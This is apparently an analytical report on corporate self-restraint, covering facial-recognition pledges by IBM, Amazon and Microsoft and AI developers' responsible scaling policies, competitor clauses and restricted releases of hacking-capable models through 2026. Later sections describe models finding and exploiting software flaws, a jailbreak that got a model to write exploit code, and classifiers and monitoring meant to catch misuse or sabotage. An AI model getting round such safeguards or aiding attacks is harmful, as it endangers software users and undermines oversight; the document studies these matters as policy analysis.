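IBM made the broadest promise of the three, and it was the first to come into question. In September 2020 the company described one-to-many matching as the type of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance" and racial profiling. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration, for a platform that would do one-to-many matching. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* found that the project would start with fingerprints, then add facial matching for immigration and finally for police.

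IBM denied that it had broken its word. It said the platform was not a general-purpose product and could not take in video, which anyone scanning a crowd would typically need. This is a fair distinction between searching stored photographs and watching a street, but it does not address the danger of misidentifying a suspect, which was much of the complaint in 2020. The commercial circumstances had also changed. The business IBM gave up had earned little, but three years later a government offered it a large contract for similar work.

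IBM's lobbying had shifted to other issues sooner. When the police reform bill returned to Congress in March 2021, Padilla (2021), an IBM vice president, wrote in support of it and gave four reasons, none of which concerned facial recognition.

Amazon's one-year halt has lasted much longer than it promised. The company extended it indefinitely in 2021, and AWS, its cloud business, still had it in its service terms in May 2026. Those terms bar police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. But they also set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use the same feature in criminal investigations:

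- A trained person must examine the evidence before the agency acts on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties.
- The agency must tell the public how it uses facial recognition.
- It may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a court order, unless there is a threat of death or serious harm.

The two sets of rules suggest that Amazon's halt does not cover every agency that investigates crime. After a Justice Department disclosure about the FBI's use of Rekognition, Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the halt applied to the bureau. Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation and that the service had many functions besides comparing faces. In Britain, a former employee alleged in a lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition's facial recognition to UK police, which the company denies, according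 to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

Amazon's halt on Rekognition does not cover its Ring doorbell cameras. Ring works extensively with police departments and has announced that it will enable facial recognition, according to a shareholder resolution published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based campaign group. Investors may find it harder to press Amazon now than in 2020. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026) reported in February that the company planned to block a shareholder vote on a proposal about its sales to the US Department of Homeland Security and Israel's military.

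Of the three companies, Microsoft has changed its promise the least. In July 2025 it still prohibited use of its face recognition service "by or for" US police departments and required other customers to apply for access. In 2024 it also barred police anywhere in the world from using its Azure OpenAI service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras.

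Congress has not passed the federal law that Microsoft was waiting for. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that members of Congress reintroduced a moratorium on biometric surveillance in September 2026. The bill would require Congress to authorise federal biometric systems explicitly, so even if it passed, it might not set rules for the city police departments that Microsoft's promise covers.

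### Who supplied the police instead

Clearview AI, a start-up that lets police search billions of photographs collected from the internet, did not join the others, as Security Boulevard's *IBM Jumps on BLM Bus, Drops Failing Facial Biz* (2020) noted that week. Specialist suppliers also stayed in the market. In 2026 POST, the British parliament's science office, named NEC, Cognitec and Idemia among the main suppliers of facial recognition to UK police. The Home Office has also had an Idemia algorithm tested for a planned national matching service, according to its *Summary* (2025).

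British police use of facial recognition has grown considerably. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, which scans people as they walk past a camera. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reported that the Home Office is paying for 40 more camera vans, bringing the total to 50, enough for every force to have one. Amazon's and Microsoft's 2020 promises did little to prevent this growth, because Microsoft's applied only to the United States and other companies could supply British forces.

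American police could also get facial recognition from a federal agency. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reported that ICE, the federal immigration agency, wanted to give its tool to thousands of police officers. A company that refuses to sell to police departments cannot stop an agency from giving them a rival's product.

Smith had predicted something like this in 2020, when he warned that the country and its Black citizens would not be well served if all the responsible companies left the market to those "not prepared to take a stance". His warning is a good argument for a law that binds every supplier, but a weaker one for Microsoft to start selling, because police could still have bought from Clearview if Microsoft's terms were too strict.

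It is less certain how much demand moved to the specialists. Microsoft had no sales to US police departments and IBM's facial recognition business was small, so only Amazon could have lost many police customers, and growth in Britain does not prove that it did. The specialists may have kept a market that was already mostly theirs. Either way, police who wanted the technology could still get it.

Police were a small part of IBM, Amazon and Microsoft's business, and many of the companies' other customers, employees and investors might object to selling to them. Idemia and Cognitec specialise in identifying people, and police and border agencies are among their natural customers, so a public promise to stop would have cost them far more and pleased fewer of their customers. Reputation alone does not explain the difference, because NEC, which did not stop selling to police, is also a large and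 well-known electronics company.

A ban on police use avoids this problem because it applies whichever company is selling, whether Microsoft or Clearview. San Francisco voted for such a ban in 2019. *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that Milwaukee's police had stopped using the technology by September 2026, after a ban in their department. Each ban covers only one city's police.

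## How responsible scaling policies were adopted and loosened, 2023 to 2026

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their promises about facial recognition during a public crisis, and people argued for years about what the promises covered. In September 2023, AI developers began making promises in advance, in responsible scaling policies, and within two years every leading American developer had published one. Fewer of them promised to stop development, and in 2026 Anthropic, the first to make that promise, withdrew its commitment to stop even if competitors did not.

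### How one threshold works

Anthropic's (2023) responsible scaling policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and borrows its structure from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what they could do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help, which Anthropic defined as succeeding at half of a list of test tasks.

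For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the policy worked like this:

1. Anthropic would test the model every three months, and also whenever its "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvement in methods. Anthropic wanted the tests to raise the alarm early, at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm at one test could then be no more than two-thirds of the way to the danger point by the next.

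2. The alarm triggered two sets of safeguards. Before training the model further, Anthropic needed security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal it, and that even a state would find stealing it expensive. Before anyone used it, world-class experts had to try to get seriously useful help with a weapon out of it, and fail. Anthropic would also monitor use automatically and keep records for at least 30 days.

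3. If the security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the result. If the alarm had been too cautious, it would write new tests and carry on. If the model really was close to the danger point, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed that point, Anthropic would lock it away and consider deleting it.

Anthropic made a general promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its own requirements. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

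Anthropic mostly refused to use competitors' behavior as a reason to loosen its rules. It could lower a model's rating if dangerous information became widely available, but not if other companies' models were the source. If those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It said it might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, after consulting governments.

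Anthropic still controlled much of the process, since it wrote the tests, ran them, judged the results and could amend the policy with its board's approval. The biological threshold had no pass mark like the one for self-copying, so someone would have to decide what counted as a substantial increase in risk.

### Who adopted a policy, and why

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026), which had hoped to start a "race to the top", counts both companies as followers and says they adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight. The order of events is consistent with imitation, but at least two other factors also influenced the companies.

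The British government was preparing an AI safety summit for November 2023 and asked leading developers to publish their policies on several subjects, including "responsible capability scaling". In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the request and said it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. In late October, days before the summit, OpenAI announced the team that would write its framework.

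The other was that the people involved already knew one another's ideas. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI. Anthropic credited the design of its policy to Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI, and to ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. OpenAI had worried about racing before Anthropic existed. In its 2018 charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI may therefore have taken the idea from the same people as Anthropic did, though that doesn't explain why it acted in December.

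The cause is easier to identify for the companies that published later. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, whose signatories had until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish theirs. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) all published that February, although xAI's framework was only a draft until August. Anthropic's policy had already been public for seventeen months when these four published, so the deadline probably prompted them more than Anthropic's example did. By METR's count, at least eight of the eventual signatories still had no policy in December 2025.

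| Date | Who adopted a policy | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Its own initiative, using ARC Evals' design |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Some mixture of imitation, a government request and shared ideas |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The same mixture, with the Seoul summit days away |
| February 2025 | Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, xAI | The deadline they had accepted at Seoul |
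| From mid-2025 | Any large developer covered by the new laws | Legal duty |

Anthropic's example may still have influenced the later companies by showing governments what to ask for. Governments also influenced Anthropic, which said that its 2023 policy drew on proposals from the UK, the EU and the United States.

In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. The code calls for developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign, and Felstead notes that its duties to evaluate models and reduce their risks raise the minimum standard for all developers at once.

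California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and its requirement to publish a framework and follow it took effect in January 2026, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for New York's similar RAISE Act. Anthropic's policy spread most strongly through legislation, which made a voluntary practice mandatory for competitors.

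The law requires less than developers do in practice, though. California's SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Developers have also begun to keep one document for the law and another for their own promises. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI said that its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A company may therefore face no legal penalty for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary document.

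### What the followers copied

Developers readily copied the form of Anthropic's policy. They all tied safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, and nearly all of them covered biological and chemical weapons and hacking. Their lists of risks also grew more alike. Anthropic started with misuse and self-copying, then added a threshold for models that speed up AI research in October 2024. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion and autonomy, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped both as main categories and tracked three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. By then the companies were borrowing from one another, and it is hard to say which was leading.

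The Seoul signatories had promised to halt development if necessary, but a third of the policies that METR compared had no condition for doing so, and some of the others were vague. In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to "Critical" abilities, the level at which it requires safeguards during development.

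This is roughly what one would expect given the companies' incentives. A company can adopt thresholds without losing a customer, and doing so gives it something to show governments. Promising to halt development also has no immediate downside, but keeping the promise could put the company behind its competitors, so companies that take such promises seriously have the most reason to avoid making them.

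### The biological safeguards of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the biological-risk threshold that required them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after its tests triggered an early warning about similar dangers.

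Anthropic's main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read what users type and what the model writes and block anything that looks like help with a weapon. Anthropic has since said that other companies use classifiers "in a similar vein".

Three competitors had adopted similar safeguards in less than three months. They were probably responding separately to the same danger, because their models were gaining similar knowledge of biology at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) quoted OpenAI in mid-April, five weeks before Anthropic acted, as already expecting systems that would soon create "meaningful risk of severe harm". Anthropic's release may have made the decision easier for the others by showing that customers would accept the safeguards.

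The policies still seem to have made a difference. All three companies had ambiguous test results and a product ready to sell, and a company with no written threshold could have called the results inconclusive and carried on. Because they had committed in advance, they had to explain publicly why a model did or didn't need protection. But all three added the safeguards and released their models, so 2025 showed that they were willing to add protection, but not whether any of them would stop. Anthropic later said it had been able to apply ASL-3 on its own "at reasonable costs".

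Other developers did less, or acted later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety assessment, and didn't describe its filters for biological and chemical questions until August. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released open-weight models that year, and developers can't attach lasting filters to models that other people run on their own computers. Anthropic had foreseen this problem in 2023, when it wrote that a model with ASL-3 abilities might never pass its expert tests if the developer released the weights. Meta's and DeepSeek's models may have been too weak to need such protection. OpenAI checked for this danger before releasing its own open-weight models that August. It retrained one of them to be as dangerous in biology as it could, and concluded that the result was still below its "High" threshold.

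Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, there would be evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could act on inconclusive evidence in its own products, but it could not expect that evidence to persuade competitors.

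### Relaxing the rules if a rival does

OpenAI made the first changes to its framework in April 2025. Testing for whether a model could spread disinformation stopped being mandatory, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this and of a new competitor clause. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attached four conditions:

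- OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements.
- It would judge that doing so did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these, because a company will hesitate to lower its standards if it has to announce it. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous model to everyone, a second one adds little to the total risk, so OpenAI could meet this condition in the cases where the clause applies. Keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's doesn't help much either if the rival has none.

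Anthropic had been loosening its policy in smaller steps, recorded in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In October 2024 it decided that the self-copying ability it had described a year earlier would no longer require ASL-3 safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. It also doubled the interval between its regular tests to six months and dropped the sixfold safety margin because nobody could measure it reliably. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the security requirement so that Anthropic no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

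Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, testing every three months had left its staff little time to improve the tests. Anthropic was also candid about its lapses, and its page of policy updates still lists those it found in the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). But Anthropic was revising requirements that it had to meet itself, and it tended to revise them as its models approached them.

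The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The old version committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also replaced some of the old requirements with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

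An appendix about competitors still includes a duty to delay. The duty applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
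| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor is careless or hard to assess | No commitment to delay |

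The last row isn't in the appendix but follows from the other rows. It describes the situation that people who worry about an AI race usually have in mind. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic would have had that freedom anyway, and the addition gives competitors nothing to rely on.

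The rewrite also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on the ground that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose, an argument it had rejected in 2023. If Anthropic uses this argument, it must publish how it compares with its competitors, how far the comparison influenced its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major part, the decision needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees. OpenAI's clause requires an announcement but no such approval.

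### Whether conditional restraint binds anyone

Anthropic's defence is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others went on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The strictest security standard from the research organisation RAND, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, is also "currently not possible" to meet and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but this would have defeated their purpose.

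This is a serious argument, but it depends on the company that stops being much more careful than those that continue. In Gan's model, where the three laboratories are alike, a catastrophe becomes less likely when one nearly stops, even though the other two keep going. A lone pause does harm only if losing that company's caution raises the risk more than slowing development lowers it. Anthropic may be right that it is the more careful company, but its rivals can believe the same about themselves, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will stop.

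Conditional promises can work, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so critics go too far when they object that nobody is bound if every developer's restraint depends on the others'. But the firms in that model start by holding back and can see each other's progress. The value of a conditional promise depends on what the developer does when it isn't sure about its rivals.

OpenAI's clause handles uncertainty better. Its safeguards stay in place until a rival releases something dangerous without them, so the company keeps them when it is unsure what rivals are doing. Anthropic's appendix requires a delay only if the company has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has good safeguards, so uncertainty removes the duty. Suppose it has four such competitors and thinks each is 90% likely, independently of the others, to have good safeguards. The chance that all four do is only about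 66%, which is not strong evidence. Two careful companies with the same appendix could each have no duty to delay just because neither knew enough about the other's safeguards.

Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and outside experts must review it if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. If every developer did this, Anthropic could be confident enough about its rivals to trigger its own duty to delay. For now, a rival that publishes nothing frees Anthropic from that duty at no disadvantage to itself.

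In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader also waits because it expects both firms to hold back once they are level, whereas Anthropic's duty as a leader ends when it loses its lead. Unless the company catching up can show that it is careful, both companies would race once the waiting ended.

### The policies in late 2026

The question became pressing that autumn, because Anthropic was approaching the threshold that its appendix depends on. Anthropic had defined that threshold in several ways. From April 2026, it would be met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, with automated research as a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied a model's effective compute by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

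In July Anthropic narrowed the definition to exclude cases where AI was speeding up research but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress were slowing. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold was meant to identify the start of AI improving itself ever faster. It admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's assessment then changed within days, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compares successive versions of the company's filing to investors. In the 2 November version, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", rather than on what it had observed in current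 models. On 9 November, it had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded with some uncertainty that this model alone did not meet the threshold.

Outsiders can't check a judgement like this very well. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold, and METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's figures that it was about 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably hadn't. The November decision rests on forecasts, and Anthropic kept METR from publishing some of them, saying they could help other developers go faster. Competitors are in effect being asked to take the danger seriously without seeing some of the evidence for it.

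Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to pause. The policy calls for ambitious security research, records of all important AI development, searches of those records by other AI systems for signs of sabotage, systematic checks of whether Claude behaves as intended, and risk reports with outside review. In 2023, Anthropic guessed that a model able to greatly boost AI research might belong at ASL-4. Its policy at the time would then have required it to stop training until the ASL-4 safeguards were ready.

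The competitor appendix now matters in practice because it covers a highly capable model that Anthropic already has or "will imminently develop". Any duty to delay depends on what Anthropic can establish about its rivals. The company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the first filing, the industry commentator Mowshowitz (2026) took this to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

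Anthropic was also considering tightening its policy to keep people in control of designing frontier models. According to *Anthropic警示* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company said in its filing of 2 November that it did not intend to let Claude design such models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became possible.

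## Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to hacking-capable models in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a finished model better than anything it was selling, because it judged the model too good at hacking for public use. It did so even though, six weeks earlier, it had withdrawn its promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Nine weeks after holding back Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. By September, OpenAI was selling a model that it had given its highest rating for cyber risk.

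### What Anthropic held back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. In a few weeks it found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. According to Axios, Anthropic's best public model had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software.

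An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. In testing, Mythos Preview reproduced a flaw and wrote a working exploit on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

Those results are Anthropic's own, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found a large jump. The institute measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview was well above that trend, and so was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

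Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Google, a direct competitor, also joined and was using the model while Anthropic withheld it from the public. OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not launch partners.

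Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview, but it wanted to sell models of its class eventually. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to try them on a weaker model. It set no date and named no test that the safeguards had to pass, so a rival that wanted to wait alongside Anthropic could not have known how long to wait or what standard the safeguards had to meet. OpenAI had at least promised to revisit its decision on GPT-2 after six months. Anthropic did describe the model thoroughly. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the 244-page account of its abilities and risks was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling.

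### How OpenAI and Google responded

OpenAI did not need Anthropic's example to see that it would have to control access. It had opened Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders, two months before the Mythos announcement. Its models' scores on contests in which players break into practice systems had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was planning as though every new model could reach "High" on its cyber scale. Other developers also seem to have been planning for this problem separately. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, found in February that most developers' safety frameworks already included ways of identifying extreme cyber risks.

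OpenAI also declined to follow Anthropic in restricting access. Around 23 April, just over two weeks after the Mythos announcement, it released GPT-5.5 to the public. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that the model was nearly level with Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs in recent tests. Anthropic had expected rivals to need at least six months to catch up. OpenAI's release departs from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a follower races until it catches up and then holds back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", and a company that sees a rival's restraint that way has little reason to copy it.

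Almost anyone could use GPT-5.5, but it would not do everything for everyone. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and shows how each handles the same publicly known flaw:

- The ordinary model refused to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for vulnerable versions.
- The same model, with its safeguards adjusted for vetted defenders, wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live website.
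- GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialists such as those whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, prepared the live attack and broke into a test server.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than the ordinary model, and did not mean it to be much more capable. The public model therefore already had nearly all of the restricted model's capabilities, and anyone who found a way around its refusals could use them.

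Google's response looked more like Anthropic's. In July, Popa and Flynn's *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026) announced a model for finding and repairing software flaws that only governments and trusted partners could use. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no selection criteria, price or date for general release. But Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* states that Google runs background checks on applicants and bars partners from sharing or reselling access.

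Imitation of Anthropic is more plausible for Google than for OpenAI, because Google had been part of Glasswing since April. But by July Google could also have copied OpenAI, and it had seen the US government restrict both companies' newest models. Google also gave up less than Anthropic had, because its restricted model was a specialised version of a small, cheap one that stayed on sale. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that Google did the same with the next generation.

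xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) promises measures against the use of its models for weapons of mass destruction and large-scale violence. The company published it more than three months before the Mythos announcement, so it is no evidence that xAI followed Anthropic.

### Nine weeks to a public version

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expanded its restricted programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It wrote that general release would need "highly robust safeguards", which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public one week later.

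Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners on the same day with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 differed in having classifiers that checked users' requests. These sent risky-looking requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model too weak to do much harm with them, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explained.

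On 2 June, Anthropic described making safeguards both strong and precise as an unsolved problem. It is unlikely to have solved it within a week, and for Fable 5 it largely gave up precision. It set the classifiers to allow only requests that looked clearly safe, knowing that this would block many that were probably harmless. It had also doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before the launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the alternative was to hold the model back for "weeks or months" while the safeguards improved.

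Most customers would not have noticed the blocks. Anthropic's early data, reported in Fortune (2026), showed that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. But that figure covers all sessions, and most people never ask about software vulnerabilities, so professional network defenders would have met the blocks far more often.

By then GPT-5.5 had been on sale for nearly seven weeks. There is no evidence that this determined Anthropic's release date, but each week Anthropic waited, it lost customers who could get a similarly powerful model from OpenAI, and waiting protected the public less than it had in April.

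### The government's interventions in June

Fable 5 was available for three days. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The directive gave no details of the government's concern, and most of what is known about that concern comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the discovery to researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit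 one of them.

Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is correct, the government withdrew Fable 5 for something people could already do with models it left on the market. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

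The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming work. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

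Before Anthropic's restrictions had ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages but not to need government approval for each customer.

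OpenAI agreed, but *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. OpenAI placed the model below "Critical", the top level of its cyber scale. In tests on Chrome and Firefox, the model had found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not put together a complete attack by itself. Mills reported on 8 July that the administration had lifted the restrictions after a centre within the Commerce Department carried out testing. OpenAI set general release for the next day (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

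In June, Anthropic and OpenAI held back similar models within weeks of each other. Anthropic was following a government order and OpenAI a government request, so neither was copying the other. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limit as voluntary. An executive order that month had asked for a framework under which companies could choose to show the government new models up to 30 days early, but officials had not yet worked out the details.

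Government pressure of this kind can solve part of competitors' problem, because a company loses less by waiting if its main rival has to wait too. In June it did so clumsily. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days while GPT-5.5 remained available, and the company that had warned most loudly about its own model was the first to have one taken off the market. If the government had left GPT-5.6 alone, other developers could have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet about what their models could do. The measures applied to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 did not affect Kimi K2.7.

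### A "Critical" model on general sale

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" abilities in Astra, its next model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

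By 1 September OpenAI was sure. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, which raised the suspicion that some of the answers had been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert assessment, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

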